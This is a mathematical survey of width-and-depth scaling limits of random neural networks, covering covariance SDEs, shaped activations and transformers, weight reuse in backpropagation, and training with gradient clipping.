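With $k$ inputs, the whole covariance matrix stays random. Let $V_l$ be the $k\times k$ matrix of neural covariances in layer $l$ of a linear network. Given this layer, the values of one neuron in the next layer on all $k$ inputs form a Gaussian vector with covariance $V_l$, and different neurons are independent. Hence

$$V_{l+1}=V_l^{1/2}\Big(\frac1n Z^\top Z\Big)V_l^{1/2},$$

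where $Z$ is an $n\times k$ matrix of independent standard Gaussians. The matrix in brackets is the identity plus a random symmetric matrix of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the limit is

$$dV_\tau=V_\tau^{1/2}\,dS_\tau\,V_\tau^{1/2}.$$

$S$ is a symmetric matrix of Brownian motions, with variance $2\tau$ on the diagonal and $\tau$ elsewhere. This compact form comes from *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit* (Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues, 2026). In the equivalent version of Li, Nica and Roy, the noises driving $V^{ab}$ and $V^{cd}$ have covariance $V^{ac}V^{bd}+V^{ad}V^{bc}$ per unit of time.

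Given $V_T$, the network's outputs on the $k$ inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance $V_T$. Because $V_T$ is random, the network is a mixture of Gaussian processes, and no single kernel describes it. The laws for all pairs of inputs do not determine the joint law for three.

The correlation $\rho$ between two inputs follows its own equation,

$$d\rho=-\tfrac12\rho(1-\rho^2)\,d\tau+(1-\rho^2)\,dB .$$

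An infinitely wide linear network of fixed depth would leave $\rho$ unchanged. To see what happens in the proportional limit, write $\rho=\tanh\Theta$. By Itô's lemma,

$$d\Theta=\tfrac12\tanh(\Theta)\,d\tau+dB .$$

The drift pushes $\Theta$ away from zero, so over a long time $\rho$ tends to $1$ or $-1$. For orthogonal inputs and $L=n$, the standard deviation of $\Theta$ is between 1 and 1.31, and $\Theta=1$ corresponds to a correlation of 0.76. Orthogonal inputs thus typically become strongly correlated, with a random sign, even though the network is linear.

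### Why the activation must become nearly linear

With an ordinary ReLU, the correlation has no such SDE. Each layer changes $\rho$ to $f(\rho)$, where $f$ comes from the covariance equation. This change does not shrink as the width grows, so the correlation has reached 1 after any positive time $\tau$. At infinite width, $1-\rho$ falls roughly like $9\pi^2/(2l^2)$ with depth $l$.

Li and Nica (2023), in *Differential Equation Scaling Limits of Shaped and Unshaped Neural Networks*, magnify this small difference. They study $u=l^2(1-\rho_l)$ and find an SDE for it in the proportional limit. Their theorem has a sign error in the drift. The correct equation is

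$$du=2u\Big(\frac{1-\sqrt{2u}/(3\pi)}{\tau}+1\Big)d\tau+2\sqrt2\,u\,dB ,$$

with $+1$ where the paper has $-1$. The equation for $\log u$ that they use in their simulations already has the right drift. We can check the sign by following two nearly equal inputs through one layer. The randomness of the weights multiplies $1-\rho$ by a factor whose logarithm has mean close to $-2/n$ and variance close to $8/n$. The factor's mean is therefore above 1 while its typical value is below 1.

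To keep the correlation away from 1, the activation must approach a linear function as the network grows. Li, Nica and Roy replace the ReLU by

$$\varphi_n(x)=\Big(1+\frac{c_+}{\sqrt n}\Big)\max(x,0)+\Big(1+\frac{c_-}{\sqrt n}\Big)\min(x,0).$$

With $c_+=0$, $c_-=-1$ and width 150, negative numbers keep 92% of their size instead of becoming zero. Martens and colleagues (2021) and Zhang and colleagues (2022) had already reshaped activations in a similar way and found that deep networks without normalisation layers then trained much faster. They chose the shapes using numerical criteria based on infinite-width calculations, which do not show how the shape should depend on width.

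The exponent $1/2$ follows from a short calculation. Any function with one slope for positive and another for negative numbers is a multiple of $x$ plus $\delta|x|$, where $\delta$ is half the difference between the slopes. For two correlated Gaussians $g$ and $\hat g$, the cross terms $g|\hat g|$ and $|g|\hat g$ have mean zero by symmetry. The nonlinearity therefore changes the average correlation only by

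$$\delta^2\big(\mathbb E|g\hat g|-\rho\big)$$

to leading order. If $\delta$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$, this is of order $1/n$ per layer and adds up to a finite drift over a number of layers proportional to $n$. With slopes that approach 1 more slowly, all correlations jump to 1. With slopes that approach 1 faster, the nonlinearity disappears and only the linear network's equation remains.

At the critical rate the correlation follows

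$$d\rho=\Big(\nu(\rho)-\tfrac12\rho(1-\rho^2)\Big)d\tau+(1-\rho^2)\,dB,\qquad \nu(\rho)=\frac{(c_+-c_-)^2}{2}\big(f(\rho)-\rho\big).$$

The activation affects only the drift $\nu$. The noise and the distribution of $q$ are the same as in a linear network, so $\log q$ now has variance $2T$ instead of $5T$. Li, Nica and Roy simulated 8,192 networks of width and depth 150, with a starting correlation of 0.3 and the slopes above. The SDE closely matched the distribution of the final correlation, which is spread over most of the range from $-1$ to 1. Without the random fluctuations, the equation $d\rho/d\tau=\nu(\rho)$ predicts a single value of about 0.38.

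A smooth activation needs a similar change. If $\varphi(0)=0$ and $\varphi'(0)=1$, then $s\varphi(x/s)$ with $s=a\sqrt n$ is nearly linear, and the variance for one input satisfies

$$dq=\frac1{a^2}\Big(\tfrac34\varphi''(0)^2+\varphi'''(0)\Big)q(q-1)\,d\tau+\sqrt2\,q\,dB .$$

The solution can reach infinity in finite time exactly when the factor in large brackets is positive. For tanh the factor is $-2$, so this cannot happen. For the softplus function $\log(1+e^{x+x_0})$, shifted and rescaled to meet the two conditions, Li, Nica and Roy state that the network is stable for $x_0\ge\log(5/4)$, but their formula gives a threshold of $\log(7/4)\approx0.56$. The shift of 0.41 in their example, which Martens and colleagues found numerically, is below this threshold, so the network is unstable.

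### Log-Gaussian residual networks

Skip connections do not remove the accumulated variance if the weight of each layer's update stays fixed as depth grows. Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, study

$$Y_l=p\,Y_{l-1}+r\sqrt2\,W_l\varphi(Y_{l-1})$$

with constants $p$ and $r$. Setting $p^2+r^2=1$ keeps the mean square from growing exponentially with depth. As in a plain network, the output is a Gaussian vector times a random factor whose logarithm becomes Gaussian, hence the name log-Gaussian.

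The theorem is cleanest for what they call balanced networks. There each neuron in each layer keeps either its positive or its negative values, with a random choice that stays fixed after initialisation. The logarithm of the mean square then has variance

$$\beta=\frac2n+\frac Ln\cdot\frac{5r^4+4p^2r^2}{(p^2+r^2)^2}$$

up to smaller terms. The first $2/n$ comes from the random input weights. The term $5r^4$ is the plain network's contribution, and $4p^2r^2$ comes from the random inner product between the old hidden state and its update.

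An ordinary ReLU residual network is harder to analyse because the skip connection preserves much of the pattern of active neurons from layer to layer. This correlates the sampling errors of different layers, so their variances no longer simply add. Active neurons also account for slightly less than half of the hidden state's squared length, an effect Li and colleagues call hypoactivation. They explain that when the active part is small, the updates are small too, so the hidden state changes direction slowly and stays longer near directions with a small active part. The effect is of order $1/n$ per layer, but it adds up when depth is proportional to $n$.

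The theorem for ordinary networks depends on a conjecture that the direction of the hidden state is nearly uniform on the sphere, with relative errors of order $1/n$ in certain moments. Simulations support the conjecture, but the paper does not prove it. For $p=r$ and $L=n$, depth raises the variance of a squared output by a factor of roughly 250 in the ordinary network and 10 in the balanced one.

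### Why the two limits of residual networks agree

The residual networks whose width and depth limits commute have $p=1$ and an update factor of $1/\sqrt L$, so $r^2=1/(2L)$. The theorem above assumes that $r$ is fixed, but if we substitute these values anyway, we get

$$\beta\approx\frac2n+\frac Ln\cdot4\cdot\frac1{2L}=\frac4n .$$

In an ordinary ReLU network, the depth cancels and the variance is still of order $1/n$, because the correlations between layers add at most about $0.75/n$. This agrees with the coupling bound, which gave a mean squared gap of the same order at every depth.

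| Network | Variance of the log mean square | $n=10{,}000$, $L=500$ | $n=L=500$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, linear | $2L/n$ | 0.10 | 2 |
| Plain, ReLU | $5L/n$ | 0.25 | 5 |
| Balanced residual, $p=r$ | $9L/(4n)$ | 0.11 | 2.25 |
| Balanced residual, factor $1/\sqrt L$ | $4/n$ | 0.0004 | 0.008 |

For small updates, the accumulated variance is about $4r^2L/n$, so whether the covariance becomes deterministic depends on how $r$ changes with depth. When $p=1$, the limits fail to commute only if the updates are large enough to make the output blow up, as Hayou and Yang remark for a standard residual network. With fixed weights $p$ and $r$ satisfying $p^2+r^2=1$ and a shaped ReLU, however, Noci, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Shaped Transformer* that the covariance has a stable random limit that depends on $L/n$.

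Li and Nica connect the two regimes by taking a plain network whose slopes differ from 1 by order $1/\sqrt L$ and letting $L/n$ tend to zero. The noise from the random matrices then vanishes, and for $c_+-c_-=1$ the correlation follows the residual network's equation $dc/dt=(f(c)-c)/2$. They also equate the covariance equations, which is not quite right because the residual network's variance grows like $e^{t/2}$ while the plain network's stays constant. The dependence on $L/n$ thus comes from the product of random matrices, each of which is close to the identity in a residual network with the factor $1/\sqrt L$.

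### Transformers with depth proportional to width

Noci and colleagues extend the covariance SDE to transformers with a fixed number of tokens $N$, while the embedding dimension $n$ and the depth grow together. Their perceptron block has two weight matrices and a shaped ReLU. For $p^2+r^2=1$, it contributes $r^2$ times the drift and $2r^2$ times the noise variance of a plain shaped network. The factor of 2 comes from the two matrices, and reducing $r$ has the same effect as reducing the depth.

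Standard attention does not fit this scheme. At a high softmax temperature, every attention weight is close to $1/N$, so each token receives nearly the average of all $N$ tokens. This changes the tokens by order one in every layer, and a higher temperature cannot remove the change. Noci and colleagues therefore subtract $1/N$ from all attention weights and add 1 to each token's weight on itself. They also make the temperature proportional to $\sqrt{n\,n_k}$ instead of the usual $\sqrt{n_k}$, where $n_k$ is the dimension of the queries and keys. The attention matrix is then the identity plus a small random correction, just as a shaped ReLU is nearly the identity function.

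The correction adds a drift that is cubic in the covariances. Since a cubic drift can make the solution blow up, the theorem guarantees convergence only until the covariance leaves a bounded region. Noci and colleagues saw instability in simulations only when they started from token vectors about ten times as long as usual. With ordinary inputs, 4,096 simulated networks of width 200 and depth 150 agreed well with the SDE, and the token vectors did not become parallel. In a preliminary language-modelling experiment, the modified transformer, which had no layer normalisation, trained about as fast as well-tuned standard transformers.

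### Where the Gaussian limit ends, and what many inputs change

For plain ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and one input, Celli proves an error bound of order $L/n$ for the Gaussian approximation, so the limit is Gaussian whenever $L/n\to0$. For linear networks with several inputs, the bound is of order $\sqrt{L/n}$. The much stricter condition on depth in Celli's general theorem is therefore far from sharp in these cases. Celli also describes a theorem of Hanin and Nica that extends the log-Gaussian limit of linear networks to non-Gaussian weights. The weight distribution affects the variance of the logarithm only through a first-layer term of order $1/n$, which vanishes in the limit.

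Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues study the eigenvalues of $V_\tau$ in linear networks with many inputs. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ satisfy

$$d\lambda_i=\sqrt2\,\lambda_i\,dB_i+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\,d\tau .$$

Each eigenvalue follows a geometric Brownian motion with an added drift that pushes it away from the others. The change in $\log\det V_\tau$ from its initial value is Gaussian with mean $-k(k+1)\tau/2$ and variance $2k\tau$. For ten inputs that start orthogonal with variance 1, the geometric mean of the eigenvalues is typically about $e^{-5.5}\approx0.004$ at $L=n$, while their average has expectation 1, so the covariance matrix is nearly singular.

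The sum over $j$ has $k-1$ terms, so the eigenvalues spread apart at a rate proportional to the number of inputs. If $k$ goes to infinity after the width and depth, with time measured by $kL/n$, the histogram of the eigenvalues converges to a deterministic law called the free log-normal. For $kL/n=0.1$ and eigenvalues that all start at 1, this law covers the range from 0.50 to 1.80. Li and colleagues compared this prediction with a network of width 10,000 with 5 layers and 200 inputs. Many inputs can make the infinite-width covariance inaccurate even when $L/n$ is 0.0005. The theorem takes the limits one after the other, so it does not cover networks in which width, depth and the number of inputs all grow together.

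## What happens when the same weight matrix is used more than once?

When a layer draws a fresh matrix and uses it once, the matrix is independent of the vector it multiplies. Reuse destroys this independence. To see the effect, take a vector $x$ with $\|x\|^2=n$ and an $n\times n$ matrix $W$ with independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/n$, and multiply first by $W$ and then by its transpose:

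$$(W^\top Wx)_i = x_i\sum_k W_{ki}^2+\sum_{j\ne i}x_j\sum_k W_{ki}W_{kj}.$$

In coordinate $i$ of $W^\top Wx$, the sum that multiplies $x_i$ has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.014 at width 10,000. The other term has mean zero and variance close to 1. So $W^\top Wx$ equals $x$ plus noise of order one in each coordinate. If we replace $W^\top$ with an independent copy, only the noise remains, and this difference does not shrink as the width grows.

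Backpropagation multiplies by transposes in this way. Yang (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, gives the example $f(x)=\tfrac12\|Wx\|^2$, a network with one hidden layer and a squared activation. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is $W^\top Wx$, which has mean $x$. Replacing $W^\top$ with the transpose of an independent copy of $W$ would incorrectly give a mean of zero.

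Many calculations for wide networks nevertheless use independent copies of the weight matrices in the backward pass. Yang credits Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) with discovering that this simplification gives good predictions. It later became known as the gradient independence assumption.

### Gaussian conditioning

Suppose we know the product $y=Wx$. Each row of $W$ is a Gaussian vector whose component along $x$ is independent of its components in all orthogonal directions. The product $y$ determines the components along $x$ and carries no information about the others. Given $y$, the matrix therefore has the same law as

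$$\frac{y\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}+\widetilde W(I-P), \qquad P=\frac{xx^\top}{\|x\|^2},$$

where $\widetilde W$ is a fresh copy of $W$. For any vector $g$ that depends on $W$ only through $y$, this gives

$$W^\top g=\frac{\langle y,g\rangle}{\|x\|^2}\,x+(I-P)\widetilde W^\top g .$$

The effect of reuse depends on how well $g$ aligns with $y$. When $g=y$, the coefficient of $x$ is $\|y\|^2/\|x\|^2\approx1$, as in the example above. If $g$ is independent of $y$ and has coordinates of order one, the terms of $\langle y,g\rangle$ mostly cancel, and the coefficient is only of order $n^{-1/2}$.

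The same method works after several multiplications by $W$ and $W^\top$. Each known product fixes the matrix in one more direction, and the rest is still independent noise. Bolthausen (2012) used this method for equations from the theory of spin glasses, which are magnetic systems with random interactions. Bayati and Montanari (2011) used it for an algorithm that recovers a signal from noisy measurements. Yang applies it to almost any network by writing the computation as a list of steps and conditioning each step on all the earlier ones.

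### The backward pass before training

Let the output of the residual network be $\langle v,Y_L\rangle/n$, where the readout vector $v$ has independent standard Gaussian entries. Write $g_l$ for $n$ times the gradient of the output with respect to $Y_l$. The chain rule gives

$$g_L=v, \qquad g_{l-1}=g_l+\frac1{\sqrt L}\,\varphi'(Y_{l-1})\odot W_l^\top g_l ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate.

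In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao apply Gaussian conditioning to this recursion. The forward pass reveals only one product of $W_l$, namely $W_l\varphi(Y_{l-1})=s_l\xi_l$, where $\xi_l$ is a standard Gaussian vector and $s_l=\|\varphi(Y_{l-1})\|/\sqrt n$. The later layers, and hence $g_l$, depend on $W_l$ only through this product. If $\varphi(Y_{l-1})\neq0$, the backward update therefore splits into

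$$W_l^\top g_l=\frac{\langle\xi_l,g_l\rangle}{\sqrt n}\,\frac{\varphi(Y_{l-1})}{\|\varphi(Y_{l-1})\|}+(I-P_{l-1})\widetilde W_l^\top g_l ,$$

where $P_{l-1}$ projects onto the direction of $\varphi(Y_{l-1})$. The split is exact in law at every width. The first part is the reuse term. An independent copy of the matrix would give just $\widetilde W_l^\top g_l$, with neither the reuse term nor the projection.

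The reuse term has length $|\langle\xi_l,g_l\rangle|/\sqrt n$. The vectors $\xi_l$ and $g_l$ are not independent, because $\xi_l$ affects $Y_l$ and thus the derivatives $\varphi'$ in all later layers. But if $|\varphi'|\le K$, then $\mathbb E\langle\xi_l,g_l\rangle^2\le e^{K^2}n$. The mean squared length of the reuse term is therefore at most $e^{K^2}$, which is of order $1/n$ per coordinate. The projection removes one of $n$ directions from the noise, and its effect is of the same order.

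We still have to add up the errors of all layers. The factor $1/\sqrt L$ reduces the mean squared error per layer to order $1/(Ln)$, and $L$ uncorrelated errors add up to $1/n$. If the errors all pointed the same way, the total would be $L/n$. Yao and colleagues exclude this using Gaussian integration by parts, $\mathbb E[\xi F(\xi)]=\mathbb E[F'(\xi)]$. Since $\xi_l$ reaches the later layers only through an update of size $1/\sqrt L$, the derivative supplies another factor $1/\sqrt L$, and the cross terms are small enough too. Gronwall's inequality, applied from the last layer to the first, then gives

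$$\sup_{l\le L}\mathbb E\,|g_l^i-\bar g_l^i|^2\le\frac Cn ,$$

where $\bar g$ uses independent matrices in the backward pass and $C$ depends on neither width nor depth.

The proof needs bounded first and second derivatives of $\varphi$, which excludes the ReLU. Yang's theorem covers the ReLU, but only for a fixed number of layers and without a convergence rate.

Small errors in individual coordinates can still add up in a sum over all coordinates. In a linear residual network, for example, the inner product $\langle g_l,Y_l\rangle$ is exactly the same in every layer, because the backward pass uses the transposes of the forward matrices. If the backward matrices were independent of the forward ones, the inner products at the first and last layers would have a correlation of only $1/e\approx0.37$ in a deep network of any width.

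As width and depth grow, the hidden state of a single neuron converges to the McKean–Vlasov process $\tilde X$ from the coupling proof, driven by a Brownian motion $B$. Its gradient converges to the solution of

$$dG_t=\varphi'(\tilde X_t)\big(\mathbb E\,G_t^2\big)^{1/2}d\tilde B_t .$$

This equation runs backward in depth from a standard Gaussian $G_1$, and its Brownian motion $\tilde B$ is independent of $B$. Yao and colleagues obtain the same rate for the gradient as for the hidden state, so the width and depth limits commute for gradients as well.

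The two processes are dependent even though their noises are independent, because $\varphi'(\tilde X_t)$ appears in the equation for $G$. The ReLU is the simplest example, although the theorem excludes it. A neuron that is inactive in every layer receives no gradient noise, so its $G_0$ has variance 1, compared with $1+2(e^{1/2}-1)\approx2.30$ for a neuron that is always active. The average variance over all neurons is 1.65.

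### Why the readout must be independent

The gradients $g_l$ depend linearly on the readout $v$, so changing the sign of $v$ changes the sign of every $g_l$ and leaves the forward pass unchanged. If $v$ is independent of the other weights and distributed symmetrically around zero, the product of a gradient and any forward quantity therefore has mean zero. In particular, $\langle\xi_l,g_l\rangle$ has mean zero and cannot grow in proportion to $n$.

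Yang proves that the gradient independence assumption gives the correct limits if the readout is independent of the other weights and has mean zero. To test the theory, Yang ran a 1,000-neuron LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory) for 100 steps forward and 20 steps back. The predicted gradient norms matched the simulated averages so closely that the curves overlapped.

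The independence assumption can fail if the output is the average of the last layer's activations. Suppose the last layer of a plain network computes $h=Wx$ with $\|x\|^2=n$, and the output is $\frac1n\sum_i\varphi(h_i)$. Then $n$ times the gradient with respect to $x$ is $W^\top\varphi'(h)$. This scaled gradient has a component along $x$, whose coefficient approaches $\mathbb E[Z\varphi'(Z)]$ for a standard Gaussian $Z$. For the ReLU, the coefficient is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$, and the mean square of a coordinate of the scaled gradient is 0.66, but the independence assumption gives 0.5. For an odd activation such as tanh, the coefficient is zero, and the assumption gives the right answer.

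With such a readout, the order of the limits matters even at fixed depth. If the last layer has width $m$ and the one before it width $n$, the noise has variance $m/(2n)$, while the reuse term has mean square $(m/n)^2/(2\pi)$. The reuse term becomes negligible relative to the noise if $n$ goes to infinity before $m$, but remains if both grow in proportion. Yang points out that proofs taking the widths to infinity one layer at a time therefore give a different answer in this case.

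Increasing depth does not remove the problem either. In a linear residual network with output $\|Y_L\|^2/(2n)$, the mean output for a given $Y_0$ is $(1+1/L)^L\|Y_0\|^2/(2n)$, so the mean of $g_0$ approaches $e\,Y_0$ as depth grows. With independent backward matrices, the mean of $g_0$ would be $Y_0$, which is too small by a factor of $e \approx 2.72$ at any width.

A weight-tied autoencoder reuses its weights by design. It compresses or expands its input with a series of matrices, then reconstructs the input with their transposes. Yang derives a limit for such networks that Li and Nguyen (2018) had proved under stronger smoothness assumptions. In this limit, each decoder state is a multiple of the matching encoder activation plus Gaussian noise. With one linear layer of width $m$ and an input of dimension $n$, the reconstruction is $(m/n)x$ plus noise of variance $m/n$. If the hidden layer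 is ten times as wide as the input, the mean square of the signal is therefore ten times that of the noise, even before training.

### One matrix for every layer

When a recurrent network is written out step by step, as in *Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks* (2021), every layer uses the same matrix $W$. *Tensor Programs I* (2019) points out that the usual layer-by-layer argument fails once the hidden state depends on $W$.

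Conditioning again shows what replaces it. Let $x_l=\varphi(Y_l)$, and let $U_l=Wx_{l-1}$ be the update in layer $l$. Given $U_1$, the second update has the law of

$$\frac{\langle x_0,x_1\rangle}{\|x_0\|^2}\,U_1+\widetilde W(I-P)x_1 ,$$

where $P$ projects onto $x_0$. The second update thus repeats part of the first one. For each neuron, this is the standard formula for one Gaussian variable given another when their covariance is $\langle x_0,x_1\rangle/n$. We can continue in the same way through the layers. In the infinite-width limit, the updates of one neuron form a Gaussian sequence with

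$$\mathrm{Cov}(U_s^i,U_t^i)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\big\langle\varphi(Y_{s-1}),\varphi(Y_{t-1})\big\rangle .$$

Different neurons still become independent because the rows of $\widetilde W$ are independent, so propagation of chaos still holds. However, each neuron's noise is now correlated across layers.

In a plain network, sharing the matrix does not change the distribution of any single layer, because each layer's variance depends only on the variance of the layer before. *The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) also proves that, for sequences of the same length, shared and separate weights give the same neural tangent kernel at infinite width. This kernel is the inner product of the output gradients for two inputs.

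Sharing the matrix does change the joint law of several layers. In a plain ReLU network with fresh matrices, a neuron's values in different layers are uncorrelated. With a shared matrix and an independent Gaussian start, layer 1 has correlation $f(0)\approx0.32$ with every later layer, and layer 2 has correlation $f(f(0))\approx0.49$, where $f$ is the function from the covariance equation. These correlations tend to 1 with depth, so the hidden state converges. Yang states that shared and separate weights give the same limit even for functions of all layers at once, but this is true only when the correlations vanish, as they do for odd activations without biases.

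The equivalence also requires a fixed depth. In a linear network, one expects $W^Lx$ to eventually align with the eigenvectors of the largest eigenvalues of $W$, which would not happen with a product of independent matrices. Yang reconciles this with the equivalence by noting that the largest eigenvalues differ from 1 in magnitude only by order $n^{-1/2}$, so the alignment takes more layers to appear in wider networks.

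With skip connections, even the distribution of a single layer changes, because the hidden state keeps its old updates and the new ones correlate with them. Take $Y_2=(I+W)^2Y_0=Y_0+2WY_0+W^2Y_0$, where $Y_0$ has variance 1. The three vectors are nearly orthogonal in a wide network, so the variance is $1+4+1=6$, compared with 4 for two independent matrices. Gates also carry old values forward. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs* (2018) compares simulations of a gated network with and without shared weights. The two agree well for many settings but diverge deeper in the chaotic regime, where similar inputs become less alike over time.

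In a deep residual network with a shared matrix, the factor $1/\sqrt L$ is far too large. For the linear network with 100 layers, the variance grows by a factor of 2.7 if the matrices are independent and 19 million if they are the same. The right factor is $1/L$, as for any weights that vary smoothly with depth, and the limit in width and depth is

$$\frac{d\tilde X_t}{dt}=\zeta_t, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\zeta_s,\zeta_t)=\mathbb E\big[\varphi(\tilde X_s)\varphi(\tilde X_t)\big],$$

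where $\zeta$ is a Gaussian process with mean zero, independent of $\tilde X_0$. For a Lipschitz activation, the depth error per neuron does not grow with the width, because the largest singular value of $W$ stays close to 2.

This limit is not a Brownian SDE. Its paths are smooth in depth, and their next movement depends on their whole past. The variance alone no longer satisfies a closed equation. We need the covariance $C(s,t)=\mathbb E[\tilde X_s\tilde X_t]$ for all pairs of depths, which solves

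$$\frac{\partial^2C}{\partial s\,\partial t}=\mathbb E\big[\varphi(\tilde X_s)\varphi(\tilde X_t)\big], \qquad C(s,0)=C(0,t)=C(0,0).$$

In the linear case with $C(0,0)=1$, the solution is $\sum_k(st)^k/(k!)^2$. The variance at the last layer is 2.28, compared with 2.72 for independent matrices with the factor $1/\sqrt L$.

### Memory in recurrent networks and spin glasses

Physicists studied such limits long before deep learning. In *Chaos in Random Neural Networks* (1988), Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers considered a network that runs in continuous time,

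$$\frac{dX_t}{dt}=-X_t+g\,W\tanh(X_t),$$

where $g$ sets the strength of the connections. They replaced the input to each neuron with Gaussian noise whose covariance has to match the activity that it produces. In a steady state, the covariance $C(\tau)$ of a neuron's values a time $\tau$ apart then satisfies

$$C(\tau)-C''(\tau)=g^2\,\mathbb E\big[\tanh(\tilde X_t)\tanh(\tilde X_{t+\tau})\big].$$

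All activity dies out when $g<1$, but when $g>1$ it continues irregularly, and tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially. The "chaos" in the paper's title means this sensitivity, whereas Kac's chaos means independence between particles. The threshold comes from the eigenvalues of $W$, which fill a disc of radius 1 in the complex plane. Near $X=0$ the equation is almost linear, and small perturbations in some directions grow as soon as $g$ exceeds 1.

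Ben Arous and Guionnet (1995) gave a rigorous proof of this kind of limit for a spin-glass model in which each particle also has its own Brownian noise. They showed that the empirical measure of the paths converges to a deterministic law, even though the same random matrix acts at all times. This law is not Markovian, meaning that the present state is not enough to predict the future. Guionnet later distinguished averaged propagation of chaos, which concerns the average over all draws of the matrix, from the quenched version, which concerns a single typical draw. *Large deviations for randomly connected neural networks* (2016) extends the estimates to networks whose interactions depend on the states of both neurons. *Quantitative propagation of chaos and universality for asymmetric Langevin spin glass dynamics* (2026) continues this work.

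If the matrix is symmetric, as in the classical spin-glass models, the two kinds of reuse are the same. Since $W=W^\top$, the product $W^2x$ is again $x$ plus noise, and a neuron's earlier values return to it through its neighbours. Yang's derivation of the eigenvalue distribution of such matrices gives the size of this feedback in the linear case. The coefficients of $x$ in $W^2x$, $W^4x$ and $W^6x$ approach 1, 2 and 5, while for a matrix with independent entries they are all zero. The limiting equation for a symmetric network therefore needs a term for this feedback as well as the correlated noise.

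## Does the limit still hold after training?

The coupling proof requires each layer's matrix to be independent of the hidden state that it multiplies. The first training step already breaks this. Take the linear residual network with output $f=\langle v,Y_L\rangle/n$ and a Gaussian readout $v$, and train only the residual matrices, on one input $a$ with target $y$ and loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

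$$W_l^{(1)} = W_l+\frac{\eta\,(y-f)}{n\sqrt L}\,g_l\,Y_{l-1}^\top ,$$

where $g_l$ is again $n$ times the gradient of the output with respect to $Y_l$. The hidden state $Y_{l-1}$ depends on the matrices of all earlier layers, and $g_l$ on those of all later ones. After one step, each layer's weights therefore depend on the initial weights of every other layer.

The change to a single weight is tiny. It is of order $1/(n\sqrt L)$, while the weight itself is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so at width 10,000 and depth 100 the relative change is about 0.1%. But the changes within a row are aligned with the hidden state, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. If $Y^{(1)}$ denotes the hidden states after the step, then

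$$Y_l^{(1)} = Y_{l-1}^{(1)}+\frac1{\sqrt L}W_lY_{l-1}^{(1)}+\frac{\eta\,(y-f)}{L}\,\frac{\langle Y_{l-1},Y_{l-1}^{(1)}\rangle}{n}\,g_l .$$

The last term is of order $1/L$ in every layer and becomes a drift as depth grows:

$$dY_t^{(1)} = \frac1{\sqrt n}\,d\mathbf W_t\,Y_t^{(1)}+\eta\,(y-f)\,\frac{\langle Y_t,Y_t^{(1)}\rangle}{n}\,g_t\,dt .$$

This is not an ordinary SDE, because the noise in the next layer is no longer independent of $Y_t^{(1)}$. The gradient $g_t$ depends on the Brownian increments after depth $t$, and $Y_t^{(1)}$ depends on the gradient through the drift.

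Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, get around this by solving the untrained network first. Let $\Phi_{s,t}$ be the random matrix that carries a hidden state from depth $s$ to depth $t$ before training. Then

$$Y_t^{(1)}=\Phi_{0,t}Y_0+\eta\,(y-f)\int_0^t\frac{\langle Y_s,Y_s^{(1)}\rangle}{n}\,\Phi_{s,t}\,g_s\,ds ,$$

and this formula makes sense even though $g_s$ depends on later layers.

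We can read the output after one step from it. Before training, $f$ tends to zero as the width grows. The inner product in the integral tends to $q_0e^s$, where $q_0=\|a\|^2/d$, because hidden states and gradients are uncorrelated in the limit. Since $g_s=\Phi_{s,1}^\top v$, we also have $\langle v,\Phi_{s,1}g_s\rangle/n=\|g_s\|^2/n$, which tends to $e^{1-s}$. The product of the two factors is $q_0e$ at every depth, so all layers contribute equally and

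$$f^{(1)}\to e\,\eta\,y\,q_0 .$$

With $\eta=1/(e\,q_0)$, the output would reach its target in a single step.

### Rare explosions and gradient clipping

Zhang and Hayou prove that the output converges in probability after any fixed number of training steps, however width and depth grow, meaning that the chance that it lies more than a given distance from the limit tends to zero. But at every fixed width, the output's mean square after one step, $\mathbb E|f^{(1)}|^2$, tends to infinity with depth.

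The cause is a rare event, which is easiest to follow at width one. Suppose the weight in every layer lies between $\sqrt L/4$ and $\sqrt L/2$, so that each layer multiplies the value by at least 1.25. To leading order in the exponent, this has probability at least $e^{-L^2/8}$. The output error is then of order $1.25^L$, and so is the product of hidden state and gradient. The gradient step multiplies these two quantities, so it changes each layer's factor by roughly $1.25^{2L}$. On the next forward pass, $L$ such factors produce an output of about $1.25^{2L^2}$. The square of this output, about $e^{0.89L^2}$, outweighs the small probability, so the second moment grows at least like $e^{0.77L^2}$.

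The proof uses the same kind of event at larger widths, where it is extremely unlikely. At width 100, the resulting lower bound exceeds 1 only beyond roughly 800,000 layers. The bound rules out a general theorem in mean square, but it does not show that ordinary networks explode.

Gradient clipping, a common way to stabilise training, removes the problem. If the combined change of all matrices would have length greater than $\eta\tau$, clipping shortens it to that length. For a fixed number $K$ of clipped steps, Zhang and Hayou prove

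$$\max_{k\le K}\Big(\mathbb E\,\big|f^{(k)}_{n,L}-f^{(k)}_\infty\big|^2\Big)^{1/2}\le C_K\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}+\frac1{\sqrt L}\Big),$$

so the width and depth limits commute in mean square as well.

The proof takes the depth to infinity first, with an error bound that does not depend on the width. Zhang and Hayou bound the error in the operator norm, which covers all vectors at once. They need this because the trained network applies $\Phi_{s,t}$ to vectors that depend on the same random matrices, and the textbook bound covers only one starting vector. For the width limit, they keep the random matrices $\Phi_{s,t}$, replace the inner products with their limits and average over $Y_0$ and $v$. This leaves normalised traces such as $\frac1n\mathrm{tr}(\Phi_{s,1}\Phi_{s,1}^\top)$, which become deterministic.

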